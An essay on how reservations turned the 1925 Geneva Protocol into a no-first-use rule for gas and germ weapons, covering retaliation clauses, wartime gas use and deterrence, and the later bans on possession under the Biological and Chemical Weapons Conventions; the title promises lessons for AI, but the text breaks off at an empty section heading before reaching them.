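# Reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol: how a ban on gas and germ warfare became a no-first-use rule, and what it suggests for AI

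## The 1925 ban and the reservations attached to it

The Geneva Protocol (1925), a one-page treaty, bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but leaves states free to develop, produce and store them. Many states joined with reservations that let them use the weapons in reply to an attack. Lawmakers who want to restrict AI face a similar choice between banning some uses and banning development.

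States had tried to outlaw gas before 1925. A declaration signed at The Hague in 1899 prohibited gas-spreading projectiles, but both sides in the First World War used gas on a large scale, beginning at Ypres in Belgium in 1915. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, puts the toll at more than 100,000 deaths and a million casualties. A treaty drafted in Washington in 1922 would have banned gas too, but France objected to its rules on submarines and it never took effect.

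The next attempt came at a League of Nations conference on the arms trade, which met in Geneva from 4 May to 17 June 1925. The United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas. Zanders recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) that countries without a chemical industry saw that this would leave the producers with gas and everyone else without it. The delegates turned to a ban on use instead, and took most of its wording from the failed Washington treaty. Poland had asked for the ban to cover bacteriological methods too. When a draft omitted them, the Polish general Kazimierz Sosnkowski argued that no army could confine an epidemic to the area it attacked, and the conference put bacteriological methods back in.

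Delegates signed the Protocol on 17 June 1925, and it entered into force on 8 February 1928. The United States signed at once but did not ratify until 1975. Zanders counts 146 parties on 1 April 2025. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists two accessions since then, Honduras in June 2025 and Andorra in April 2026, which bring the total to 148.

### "As between themselves"

The ban is a single sentence in which the parties accept the existing prohibition on gas, extend it to bacteriological methods, and promise to keep to these terms "as between themselves".

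Those last words mean that a party promises not to use gas or germs against the other parties, but promises nothing to a state outside the treaty. Zanders points out that colonies and insurgent groups were outside it too, since neither could join.

The limit is less severe than the one in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, whose rules lapsed for every country in a war as soon as one of them was not a party. The Protocol has no such provision, so the parties' obligations to one another do not change when a non-party enters a war.

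A reservation is a statement a state makes on joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of some of its terms for itself. France, the first country to ratify the Protocol, attached two clauses on 10 May 1926, and most later reservations follow them closely. Under the first, a parties-only clause, the Protocol binds France only toward other parties. Under the second, the Protocol "shall ipso facto [automatically] cease to be binding" toward any enemy state "whose armed forces or whose allies fail to respect the prohibitions". The second is both a retaliation clause, because it frees France toward an enemy that uses gas, and an allies clause, because it frees France toward an enemy whose ally does so.

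Britain ratified on 9 April 1930 with reservations in nearly the same words. The Soviet Union's 1928 version had gone a little further by covering allies "de jure or in fact", which included partners with no formal alliance. Germany, Italy, Switzerland and Mexico made no reservations.

Other states chose different terms. The Netherlands, in October 1930, limited its retaliation clause to gas and left the ban on germ warfare untouched, and the United States did the same when it joined later. Syria's 1968 statement has no retaliation clause and declares only that accession does not amount to recognising Israel or entering into relations with it under the Protocol. Kuwait and Libya made similar declarations in December 1971 but added retaliation clauses. The table compares selected statements, using texts from *CBW and the Law of War* (1973), a legal study by the Stockholm International Peace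 Research Institute (SIPRI), and from the United Nations Treaty Series (1971).

| State | Parties-only clause | What triggers the release | What the state may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (1926), Britain (1930) | Yes | The enemy or its ally uses a banned weapon | Use gas or germs against that enemy |
| Netherlands (1930), United States (1975) | No | The enemy or its ally uses a banned weapon | Use gas, but not germs, against that enemy |
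| Mongolia (1968) | No | A state uses a banned weapon on Mongolia or its allies | Use gas or germs against that state only |
| Israel (1969) | Yes | The enemy, its ally, or any group or individual operating from its territory uses a banned weapon | Use gas or germs against that enemy |
| Kuwait (1971) | No | Any party uses a banned weapon | Use gas or germs against that party only |
| Libya (1971) | Yes | The enemy or its ally uses a banned weapon | Use gas or germs against that enemy |

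Summaries of these reservations can be wrong. NTI's list of parties shows Kuwait with a parties-only clause and an allies clause, and Libya without a parties-only clause. In the official texts, Kuwait's reservation has neither clause, and Libya's has a parties-only clause.

### When may a state use gas?

Customary law aside, a government considering using gas must first ask whether its enemy is a party to the Protocol. If not, the Protocol does not protect that enemy, and the government needs no reservation.

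If the enemy is a party to the Protocol and neither it nor any of its allies has used a banned weapon, none of these reservations permits a first strike with gas against it. The wording of the government's own reservation matters only if the enemy or one of its allies has broken the rule.

The two reservations of December 1971, which the United Nations Treaty Series (1972) prints together, show how much that wording can matter. Suppose that states A and B, both parties to the Protocol, are allies in a war against Libya, and that A uses gas but B does not. Libya's clause frees it from the ban toward any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, violate the ban. Libya could therefore gas B's soldiers as well as A's without breaking the treaty, even though B has kept its promise.

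In Libya's place, Kuwait would be released only "in respect of the Party which has committed the violation". It could retaliate against A with gas but would still have to observe the Protocol fully toward B.

The difference between the two reservations is greater if A never joined the Protocol. Neither Libya nor Kuwait then had any obligation to A under the treaty, and Kuwait's position toward B does not change. But Libya is now free to use gas against B, a party in good standing, because A did something it had never promised not to do. SIPRI thought this made the usual pair of clauses incoherent, since the first treats the ban as a contract that concerns only those who signed it, while the second attaches consequences to its "violation" by outsiders.

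SIPRI also noticed that the common wording does not require the victim to be the reserving state or one of its allies. On a literal reading, France could have claimed to be released from the Protocol because its enemy had gassed some third country. Mongolia's version rules out such a claim.

States can disagree about whether a banned weapon has been used, and tear gas was the standing example. Britain said in 1930 that the Protocol covered it. The United States, which used tear gas in Vietnam, said that it did not. SIPRI described what could follow from such a disagreement. One state uses tear gas, which it considers lawful. Its enemy regards this as a breach and replies with a lethal gas. The first state therefore sees the lethal gas as the first use and retaliates. The two could escalate to their worst weapons without either government breaking the law as it understood it. SIPRI doubted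 that events would unfold so neatly, but thought the first few steps quite possible.

### Does a gas attack release a state from the ban on germ weapons?

Under the French, British and Libyan reservations, the whole Protocol no longer binds the state toward an enemy that violates it. Because the Protocol covers both chemical and biological weapons, a state with such a reservation could answer a chlorine attack with anthrax without breaching the treaty.

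The Dutch and American reservations suspend the Protocol only for gas, so both countries remain bound by the ban on germ warfare whatever an enemy does. NTI describes the two countries as free to use chemical weapons after a chemical attack on them, but the trigger in the texts is somewhat broader, covering any failure to respect the Protocol's prohibitions. A germ attack would therefore also free the Netherlands to use gas.

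People seem to have viewed gas and germ weapons differently from early on. A draft convention at the League's disarmament conference in the 1930s would have made the ban on gas subject to reciprocity and the ban on germ warfare unconditional, though it never took effect. Meselson (1969), in *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, summarised the treaty as a ban on the "(first) use" of gas and the "use" of bacteriological methods, applying "first" only to gas. That summary fits the Dutch reservation well but not the French one.

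### States that made no reservation, or inherited one

A reservation works in both directions. If France may stop observing the Protocol toward Germany in certain circumstances, Germany may stop observing it toward France in the same circumstances, even though Germany made no reservation when it ratified in 1929. Germany and Switzerland, neither of which made a reservation, had no such release from their duties to each other. The Protocol therefore became a large number of bilateral arrangements with slightly different terms. SIPRI thought it possible that, in a war between alliances, if one side included a single reserving state, all of its members would treat a violation as ending their duties toward the whole enemy alliance.

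Decolonisation spread the reservations further. A newly independent state could become a party by declaring that it succeeded to its former ruler's ratification, and it then inherited any reservations attached to it. SIPRI lists Cyprus, Gambia, Jamaica, Lesotho, Malta, Mauritius, and Trinidad and Tobago as inheriting Britain's reservations. Niger inherited France's, Rwanda inherited Belgium's, and Indonesia inherited the Dutch reservation, which covers only gas. Ghana and Kenya, also former British territories, acceded in their own right and made no reservation. The records differ on how many of the inherited reservations survived. NTI's list shows none for Cyprus, Malta or Indonesia.

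A state can also object to another's reservation. Israel did so on 25 January 1972, within weeks of the Kuwaiti and Libyan accessions. It argued that the Protocol was no place for political declarations about recognition. It also argued that the two states' reservations were inadmissible to the extent that they were meant to exclude the Protocol from any conflict with Israel, because this was incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Israel took this test from article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states had adopted in 1969 but which was not yet in force. It added that the declarations could not alter duties that Kuwait and Libya already had under general international law.

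The argument is a good one for the declarations, because a ban on gas does little if a state does not observe it toward its most likely enemy. But Israel did not challenge the retaliation clauses. It announced that it would be guided by its own 1969 reservation, which has an unusually broad trigger, in dealing with both countries. SIPRI applied the same test more evenly, holding that the usual retaliation clauses, including those of Mongolia, Nigeria, Israel, Kuwait and Libya, contradicted the Protocol's object and purpose if they meant that a single breach cancelled every obligation.

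### Did the reservations change the law?

Zanders thinks the reservations mostly emphasised what the Protocol already meant. He reads it as a contract. If one party breaks it by using gas or germs, it no longer applies, and the victim may retaliate in kind. The words "as between themselves" also exclude non-parties.

The parties-only clause adds nothing to the Protocol, as SIPRI agrees, because it repeats the operative sentence. The retaliation clause does make a difference, at least on paper. SIPRI accepts that a party without any reservation could answer a breach in kind, but only within limits of proportionality and humanity. A retaliation reservation, read literally, has no such limits. After one violation, the reserving state is no longer bound by the Protocol toward that enemy for the rest of the war.

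Kalshoven (1971), a Dutch specialist in the law of reprisals, also gave the reservations more weight than Zanders does. In a letter to the Harvard lawyer Richard Baxter, he welcomed the view in Baxter and Buergenthal's *Legal Aspects of the Geneva Protocol of 1925* (1970) that duties under the Protocol are reciprocal given the reservations. If the duties are reciprocal because of the reservations, then the reservations did more than emphasize what was already in the text.

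The allies clause adds the most to what the law would otherwise allow. The idea of a contract gives no reason for B to lose its protection because A broke a promise. The closest rule in general treaty law is in the Vienna Convention, which lets any party suspend a treaty when one party's serious breach "radically changes the position of every other party". SIPRI doubted that this rule applied to the Protocol, because the Convention does not cover earlier treaties and makes an exception for provisions that protect human beings in humanitarian treaties. SIPRI also thought that, under the ordinary law of reprisals, B could be held responsible for A's use of gas only if B actively supported it. In the example above, then, Libya's freedom to gas B's troops comes only from the reservation.

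States can also be bound by customary international law, whether or not they have signed a treaty. Its rules are binding because states generally follow them and regard them as law. In 1969 it was still unsettled whether the ban on gas had become such a rule. The US Army's field manual stated that the Protocol was not binding on the United States, and *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare* (Bunn, 1969) examined whether the Protocol's principles had become so widely accepted that they applied to the country anyway. Zanders reports that most governments and scholars now consider the Protocol part of customary law, binding even on states that are not parties to it.

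If so, the parties-only clause no longer has any practical effect, since the customary ban protects even states outside the treaty. SIPRI argued that the same was true of the retaliation clause. If an enemy uses gas and a reservation suspends the treaty, the customary ban still applies, and the only exception is a reprisal, a normally illegal act that is allowed only as a means of making an offender stop its violation. A reprisal may be somewhat harsher than the original attack, but not out of proportion to it, and the rule applies in full again once the reprisal is over. In SIPRI's view, a gas reprisal could answer only the use of gas or germs, if it was lawful at all, and germ weapons were too indiscriminate to be lawful even as a reprisal. This is much stricter than a no-first-use rule, which sets no limits on a state's use of these weapons once the other side has used them.

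How far states accepted that stricter version is less clear. NTI says only that "at least the constraints on first use" have become customary. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that any use of chemical or biological weapons in international conflict was contrary to generally recognised rules. Baxter and Buergenthal noted that most NATO members voted against or abstained. Much of that resistance concerned tear gas and herbicides, so it is weak evidence against a customary ban on lethal gas. But the resolution did not deal with retaliation, and governments kept attaching retaliation clauses, as Kuwait and Libya did in 1971 and the United States did in 1975. They would hardly have done so if they thought custom had already made the clauses worthless. SIPRI's argument is sound legal reasoning, but around 1970 many governments probably did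 not yet accept its conclusion. Most have since withdrawn their reservations.

The distinction between a limited reprisal and unlimited retaliation may also have mattered less in war than in law. SIPRI conceded that governments had often used reprisals as a pretext for ignoring the law, citing submarine warfare in the First World War and bombing in the Second. On nearly every one of these readings, a state attacked with gas could lawfully reply with gas, but to do so it needed a stockpile.

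## Arsenals kept for retaliation and the record of use

No court or police force could make a government keep its promise under the Geneva Protocol, but other governments could threaten to answer gas with gas. To make that threat believable, a government needed gas in storage, shells and aircraft to deliver it, and troops trained to handle it. All of this had to be ready before a war began, because gas factories take a long time to build. The government also needed masks so that its own soldiers could keep fighting once both sides were using gas.

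Mustard gas shells kept for retaliation work just as well in a first strike, and good masks make a surprise attack safer for the side that launches it. A rival who learns of the depot cannot tell which use its owner intends, and so has good reason to build one too. The Protocol did nothing to stop this buildup. Jeanne Guillemin, writing in Friedrich, Hoffmann and colleagues' *One Hundred Years of Chemical Warfare* (2017), notes that each state could decide for itself how much research and production its defence required, even against a distant threat.

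The political scientist James Morrow sets out the logic as a game in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009). Each side gains from its own violations but loses more from its enemy's, so both can do better by holding back, provided each expects the other to answer a violation in kind. The bargain is weak if one side will not or cannot retaliate, or if one side is about to win and need not fear retaliation. If this is right, gas should be rare between enemies who both have it and more common where only one does.

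### The stockpiles

Japan signed the Protocol in 1925 but did not ratify it until 1970. In 1929 it began making gas at a factory on Okunoshima, a small island in the Inland Sea. The historian Walter Grunden, also writing in Friedrich and colleagues, gives the factory's peak monthly capacity as about 200 tons of mustard gas, 50 tons of lewisite (another blistering agent), 80 tons of a sneezing agent and 50 tons of hydrogen cyanide. Hideki Tojo, the wartime prime minister, told American interrogators in 1946 that Japan had researched chemical weapons only in a "defensive sense".

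The Protocol allowed countries to make and stockpile chemical weapons. During the Second World War, Germany made about 12,000 tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent that the Allies did not have, and American factories produced well over 100,000 tonnes of older agents. In the 1990s, the United States and Russia declared what remained of their Cold War stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention, about 28,000 and 40,000 tonnes respectively.

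The no-first-use rule allowed germ weapons on the same terms as gas. Britain tested anthrax bombs on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942 and made about five million cattle cakes containing anthrax. Its 1930 reservation would have allowed it to drop the cakes on German farmland in reply to a germ attack.

### The disaster at Bari

Even an unused stockpile can kill people. On 2 December 1943 German bombers attacked the crowded Italian port of Bari and sank 17 ships. One of them, the American *John Harvey*, was carrying mustard gas bombs for use only if Germany started gas warfare. It had arrived four days earlier. According to the Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015), the port gave the ship no priority for unloading because so few people knew about its secret cargo.

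Mustard gas dissolved in the oil floating on the harbour. According to a note that the US Navy's library has added to the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations' *Naval Armed Guard at Bari, Italy* (1946), medical staff did not know about the gas and thought that many of the oil-covered survivors were only suffering from cold and shock. They wrapped these survivors in blankets, still in their wet clothes, and left them for 12 to 24 hours while they treated more urgent cases. Men who had cleaned the oil off themselves suffered no serious harm. Of more than 800 people in hospital after the raid, 628 had mustard gas injuries, and the gas caused or contributed to 69 deaths.

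The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives a higher toll of about 100 deaths among 617 servicemen and merchant seamen. It also cites an estimate of 1,000 civilian gas casualties, but nobody recorded how many of them died.

### Wars in which both sides had gas

The main powers in Europe did not fight each other with gas on any large scale in the Second World War. Their leaders openly threatened to retaliate if it was used. *Poison gas (4-24-43)* (1943), a wartime press article, quotes Winston Churchill's broadcast of 10 May 1942, which said that Britain would not use gas unless the enemy did, but had made preparations "on a formidable scale". Papers Past's *Gas Warfare* records that on 8 June 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised full and swift retaliation against any Axis country that used gas on any of the Allies.

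Hitler's advisers were certain that Britain and the United States were as well armed with chemical weapons as Germany was. They were wrong about nerve agents, but the threat of retaliation could still deter Germany without the Allies having an equivalent weapon, as long as German leaders believed they had one.

Events in Odesa and Crimea complicate this picture. German forces used asphyxiating gas in the catacombs of Odesa in November 1941 and toxic smoke to drive Soviet fighters out of caverns at Sevastopol. In May 1942, about 10,000 Soviet soldiers took refuge in a limestone quarry near Kerch. Survivors cited in Gavin's *Is Putin using chemical weapons in Ukraine?* said the Germans pumped gas into the tunnels. By some accounts, it killed nearly 3,000 soldiers and civilians. Time magazine reported during the war that the Red Army had accused Germany of using gas at Kerch and that Berlin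 had denied it.

The Soviet Union had gas and had reserved the right to retaliate with it, but did not. Neither did Britain, although Churchill had threatened to do so on Russia's behalf only weeks before. The victims were trapped underground, and the attacks were local and easy to deny. The threat of retaliation may have prevented open gas warfare between armies but done little to prevent attacks like these.

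Japan's conduct is better evidence for deterrence, because Japan fought both China, which could not retaliate in kind, and the United States, which could. Its army used gas repeatedly in China, but Grunden reports only rare uses against American troops, such as toxic smoke on two days at Guadalcanal in January 1943. In the summer of 1944 the army ordered gas munitions back from the front so that no desperate unit could provoke full-scale retaliation by using them. Weeks before his trial, Tojo said that America's industrial capacity had convinced him that gas would be very disadvantageous for Japan. He had reason to present himself as restrained, but the 1944 order is consistent with his account.

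Threats seem to have worked less well without the weapons to carry them out. In 1942, after Japanese gas attacks in eastern China, the Chinese foreign minister, T. V. Soong, asked Washington to threaten retaliation (Welles, *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State*). Roosevelt did so in his *Statement on Japanese Use of Poison Gas* (1942), promising retaliation "in kind and in full measure". But the United States did not then have enough chemical weapons in the Pacific to retaliate on a large scale, and Japan's use of the more dangerous gases in China rose during 1942 and 1943. Grunden thinks Roosevelt's warnings may have helped to reduce it later.

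### Wars in which only one side could use it

In the three largest cases of gas warfare between the First World War and 1991, the victim had little or no means of retaliating with gas.

| War | Status under the Protocol | Estimated gas casualties | Attacker's justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Both were parties without reservations | Uncertain, often put at about 15,000 | Reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities |
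| Japan in China, 1937–45 | China was a party, Japan was not | 36,968 to 80,000 | The "smoke" it used was not poison gas |
| Iraq against Iran, 1980–88 | Both were parties, Iraq with reservations | About 100,000 Iranian troops | At first denial, then in 1988 a claim that Iran had used gas first |

Ethiopia joined the Protocol in October 1935, the month Italy invaded. Italian forces began using gas that December. Red Cross doctors documented the injuries and Emperor Haile Selassie protested to the League of Nations, but the League's members did not stop the attacks, and Italy had defeated Ethiopia by May 1936. Even a retaliation clause like France's would not have excused Italy, because Ethiopia had not used a banned weapon. Italy instead claimed a general right to punish other violations of the laws of war, such as the killing of prisoners.

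In China, observers reported the first Japanese gas attack on 18 July 1937, eleven days after the war began. Counts of how many times Japan used gas range from 886 to 2,091. The worst documented incidents involved more than tear gas. At Yichang in October 1941, Japanese forces fired gas shells for over four hours and dropped more than 300 gas bombs. An American officer who investigated found evidence of mustard gas. Grunden puts the toll at 1,600 casualties, including 600 deaths.

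The Japanese army knew how badly protected its opponents were. In 1939 its military education inspectorate published a study describing the poor quality and shortage of Chinese gas masks and the soldiers' lack of training. General Shunroku Hata, who commanded Japanese forces in China, told his interrogators that Chinese troops would "break and run" from sneezing gas and that his men could use it at any time. Another general, Masakazu Kawabe, called the gas "special smoke" and said he thought the treaties did not cover it.

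Iraq had a retaliation clause, but Iran had not used gas when Iraq began. Iran started a chemical weapons programme during the war, as one would expect from the logic of deterrence. The timing of Iraq's gas use fits Morrow's model less well. He expects a state that breaks the rules to do so at the start of a war or when it is winning, but Iraq turned to mustard gas in 1983, about three years into the war, to stop Iranian offensives.

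In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja with gas and killed thousands of Iraq's own citizens. The Protocol did not cover a government's treatment of its own population.

### Morrow's statistics

Morrow also tested his ideas on wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He split each war into pairs of enemies and scored each side's conduct toward the other on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, bombing, and chemical and biological weapons. French treatment of German prisoners in the First World War is one case. Researchers rated how serious and frequent the violations were, and Morrow combined the two ratings into a four-level scale from full compliance to noncompliance.

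Of 947 cases, 41% showed full compliance and 6% noncompliance. Chemical and biological weapons had the best compliance record of any subject and the treatment of civilians had the worst. Morrow's explanation is that a soldier can shoot a prisoner on his own initiative but cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it. Gas attacks are therefore almost always a government's decision, and the enemy knows whom to hold responsible.

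To measure reciprocity, he estimated how closely one side's compliance followed the other's, correcting for the fact that each influences the other. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, the response was between 28% and 162% stronger than in other cases. Across all the treaties, reservations made little difference. Nondemocracies that had made a reservation committed slightly more violations than those that had not, and for democracies there was no significant difference.

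Another of his results seems to support the view that treaties like the Protocol improve compliance. He grouped gas with ceasefires, bombing and naval warfare, where ordinary soldiers have little scope to break the rules on their own. Within this group, both sides complied fully in 57% of the cases where both had ratified the treaty, and in 37% of those where neither had. But no treaty on bombing has entered into force, so every bombing case falls into the unratified group. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between bombing and the other subjects.

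The record on gas also overstates restraint. If the specialist histories reported no gas use by a state, Morrow scored it as fully compliant, and he assumed that every state could have made gas. A poor country that never thought about chemical weapons thus counts as having obeyed the ban. His scores also cover whole wars, so they do not show who broke a rule first or how the enemy responded. In most of the cases that matter here, both sides complied, and Morrow acknowledges that in such cases the data cannot separate fear of retaliation from self-restraint.

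Surveys can avoid some of these problems, though they measure opinion rather than what armies do. Chilton's survey experiment, *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to comply too.

### Why did armies hold back?

Fear of retaliation explains much of the record of gas use in the Second World War, including why Japan treated China and the United States differently. It influenced the Americans too. After the bloody battle of Tarawa in November 1943, General William Porter, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, argued for using gas against Japanese positions. His superiors refused because, according to Grunden, they feared giving Hitler an excuse to use gas against an Allied landing in France.

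Germany's defeat removed that danger, but when General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using gas in an invasion of Japan, he was refused again, this time on "moral and policy grounds". And the prospect of retaliation had not stopped Britain and Germany, which both had gas, from using it heavily in the First World War, or from bombing each other's cities in the Second.

Richard Price, in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), argues that gas was different because of a stigma, which he traces back to the Hague declaration of 1899. The declaration singled out gas before any army had used it on a large scale. Over time, he argues, leaders came to see using gas, unlike using high explosives, as crossing a line. The second American refusal fits this account, as does the view of the historian John Ellis van Courtland Moon, who puts moral revulsion first among the reasons for American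 restraint. However, Britain prepared in 1940 to use gas first if German troops landed on its beaches, and a taboo is fairly weak if a government is ready to break it when in danger of losing.

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) compares gas with submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians, and argues that restraint depended on whether a weapon suited a service's established way of fighting. Submarines suited the German navy and bombing suited the Royal Air Force, so limits on both collapsed. Neither country's army had built its plans around gas. Evidence from Japan and the United States gives this argument some support. Japan never created a single branch to run its chemical warfare, and Moon found that American preparations "always lagged behind policy". Moon's *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* (1996) adds that American conduct sometimes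 conflicted with the declared policy of automatic retaliation.

These explanations are hard to separate. An army that finds gas distasteful will prepare for it badly, and a badly prepared army has more reason to fear a gas war. In *Chemical Warfare*, Brown (1968) examined political, military, economic and psychological restraints together, which seems the right approach. Fear of retaliation is the best explanation of whom Japan attacked with gas, but explaining why the United States did not use gas in 1945 also requires one of the other two explanations.

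There are also very few independent cases. A statistical study can count many pairs of enemies in the Second World War, but their decisions were connected, as the American worry about Europe shows. Ethiopia and China lacked gas, but they also had weak air forces and few allies willing to act, and Ethiopia's attacker regarded its people as colonial subjects. A stockpile might have protected the two countries, but these wars cannot show whether it would have, or what would have happened in Europe if nobody had been allowed to keep gas.

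### Who used gas first?

A retaliation clause gives a government that wants to use gas a reason to claim that its enemy has already done so. The day after Roosevelt's warning in June 1943, German propaganda on Berlin radio said that the "Anglo-Saxons" always created an alibi for using banned weapons, according to the Evening Post's *German Repudiation* (1943).

The mistake can also be honest. After the raid on Bari, some people at first thought the Germans had dropped mustard gas. A chemical warfare expert took almost a week to identify the substance, and the Naval Historical Society of Australia recounts that suspicion of the Germans ended only when someone recovered a bomb casing with American markings from the harbour. If Allied commanders had acted on the suspicion, they would have started a gas war over mustard gas from their own cargo. People could also have confused gas with explosives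 at Kerch. *Liquid Air in German Shells* (1942), in the US War Department bulletin Tactical and Technical Trends, described reports of a new German explosive there that killed by collapsing the lungs, with effects that resembled gassing.

The Protocol gave nobody the job of settling such questions, so each government judged its own case. China complained to the League about Japanese gas in 1937, and the League could do little more than repeat that the civilised world condemned such weapons. After the war, prosecutors at the Tokyo tribunal dropped the Chinese charges. Guillemin attributes this to the influence of American military intelligence, along with the growing rivalry with the Soviet Union and the prosecutors' preference for better-documented crimes.

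The Iran–Iraq War finally led to an international procedure for investigating alleged use. In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent four specialists to Iran, who found evidence of mustard gas and tabun. Further missions followed, and one in 1987 also examined Iraqi soldiers with chemical injuries but could not establish how they had been hurt. Its findings therefore did not rule out Iraq's claim the next year that Iran had used gas first. After Halabja, the US State Department suggested that Iran might also have used chemical shells there.

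In November 1987 the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports of chemical or biological attacks that any member state brought to him. Zanders notes that the Protocol was the legal basis for these investigations. Investigators could examine victims and collect samples after an attack, but they had no power to inspect Iraq's factories and depots.

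## How production and possession came to be banned

The League of Nations looked into controlling gas factories five years before the Protocol. In July 1920 Britain asked the League's military advisers, a commission of officers, about the use of asphyxiating gas. According to Zanders, they answered that gas was cruel, but no crueller than other common weapons if used only against combatants. They thought that limits on peacetime production would not stop countries from using gas in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. The League's Council still condemned gas and told the officers to look for ways of controlling its production.

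The French delegate René Viviani argued that nobody could prevent the use of gas without preventing its manufacture, and that gas manufacture would be even harder to prevent than gun manufacture. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, wanted scientists to publish all their research on war gases, hoping that no country would bother with a weapon whose secrets everyone knew.

The Treaty of Versailles had already forbidden Germany to make, import or possess chemical weapons, and some governments asked whether the victors had a similar duty. The victors never accepted one, and in the late 1920s Germany evaded the ban by testing gas in the Soviet Union.

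### The dual-use problem in 1925

At the Geneva conference, the American proposal, from Senator Theodore Burton, would have banned exports of gases "intended or designed" for war. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) describes how a technical committee consulted scientists about it. A Professor Mayer of the Collège de France replied that making medicines differed very little from making war gases. Professor Zanetti of Columbia University warned that a chemical factory could switch to war gas "almost overnight". The committee decided that a trade ban was impracticable in most cases and useless against a country with a large chemical industry of its own.

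Burton himself recognised that an export ban alone would favour the producers. The Turkish delegate, Colonel Tevfik, said that if one side in a war used gas, the other should have the right to use it too. Hungary suggested publishing every known method of protection, so that gas would no longer be worth using. Critics replied that regulating defences would imply gas warfare might still happen, and Hungary withdrew the idea.

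Arms Control Law concludes that governments could not legally restrict any other activity until they had banned use. Similarly, according to the conference's draft resolution, an export ban would have no effect until all nations gave up using these weapons. This explains why the ban on use came first. It is weaker evidence that a production ban was impossible, because the conference was about trade and never tested whether states would accept one that applied equally to all.

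### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 deal with dual-use substances through the general purpose criterion, which defines a weapon by the purpose for which someone holds a substance. The BWC applies the criterion to germs and toxins, and the CWC to toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them. Arms Control Law traces the criterion to meetings to prepare for the disarmament conference of the 1930s.

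A water company, for example, can lawfully keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water. If an army puts chlorine into a bomb to poison people, it has made a chemical weapon, even if it never drops the bomb. The type and quantity of a substance must also fit the stated purpose. A laboratory may make a little sarin, a nerve agent, to test gas masks, but the CWC limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous agents for all such purposes combined.

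The CWC also lists chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors must monitor. Chlorine is on none of these lists, but the definition of a weapon does not depend on them. A newly invented poison is therefore illegal as a weapon from the start. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 was not yet listed, but the CWC already banned its use as a weapon.

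Inspectors can only infer purpose from quantities, equipment and records. This works fairly well for chemicals, because an army needs many tonnes of gas. It works less well for germs, because a laboratory has little need to store a large stock when it can grow one from a small sample.

### Germ weapons first

In 1968 Britain proposed that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Chemical weapons were harder to negotiate because the major powers had large stocks of gas and governments still disagreed about tear gas and herbicides. Few armies had any experience with germ weapons or much confidence in them. The Soviet Union and its allies objected at first, fearing that a separate treaty would remove the pressure for a chemical ban.

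On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons altogether, even for retaliation, and would limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He kept the old policy for gas, promising only that the United States would not use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first.

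Nixon's advisers considered germ weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Some scientists also argued that an American programme would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States gave up retaliation in kind when it had another way to retaliate and did not much want the weapon. A country without nuclear weapons and with a well-armed neighbour would probably not have made the same calculation.

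The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in March 1971, and the BWC opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Its parties also promised to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, which took another twenty years.

The United States had signed the Protocol in 1925 but was still not a party to it. Opposition from the chemical industry, veterans and the army's Chemical Warfare Service had kept the Senate from voting on it in 1926. Nixon resubmitted the treaty in 1970 but maintained that it did not cover tear gas or herbicides, so the Senate Foreign Relations Committee refused to proceed. President Gerald Ford kept Nixon's interpretation but renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation around American bases, and of tear gas, except in defensive situations to save lives. This broke the deadlock, and the Senate approved the Protocol and the BWC together in December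 1974. Ford ratified both the next month, and they took effect for the United States in the spring of 1975.

### "Never in any circumstances"

Parties to the Protocol made their promise to one another, but in the BWC each party "undertakes never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The CWC uses almost the same phrase, "never under any circumstances". Zanders explains that these words keep the ban in force whatever another state does, whether or not it is a party.

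| | Geneva Protocol | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it ban use in war? | Yes | Yes, by implication, as its parties agreed in 1996 | Yes |
| Does it ban development, production and stockpiling? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must a state obey after an enemy breaks the rule? | Not toward that enemy, on the usual reading | Yes | Yes |
| Does it allow reservations? | It has no rule, and many states made them | It has no rule, so general treaty law applies | Not to its articles |
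| Does it provide for inspections? | No | No | Yes |

Despite the word "never", a state can leave either convention on about three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. But until it leaves, it may not keep a stockpile for retaliation.

The CWC nearly contained a version of the old retaliation clause. The United States wanted to keep a small share of its chemical weapons until every country able to make them had joined, and to retain the right to reply in kind. President George H. W. Bush dropped both demands in May 1991, after the Gulf War. The gas attacks of the Iran–Iraq War had already put pressure on governments. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* notes that a conference in Paris reaffirmed the Protocol in January 1989 because of those attacks.

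### The BWC and the Soviet programme

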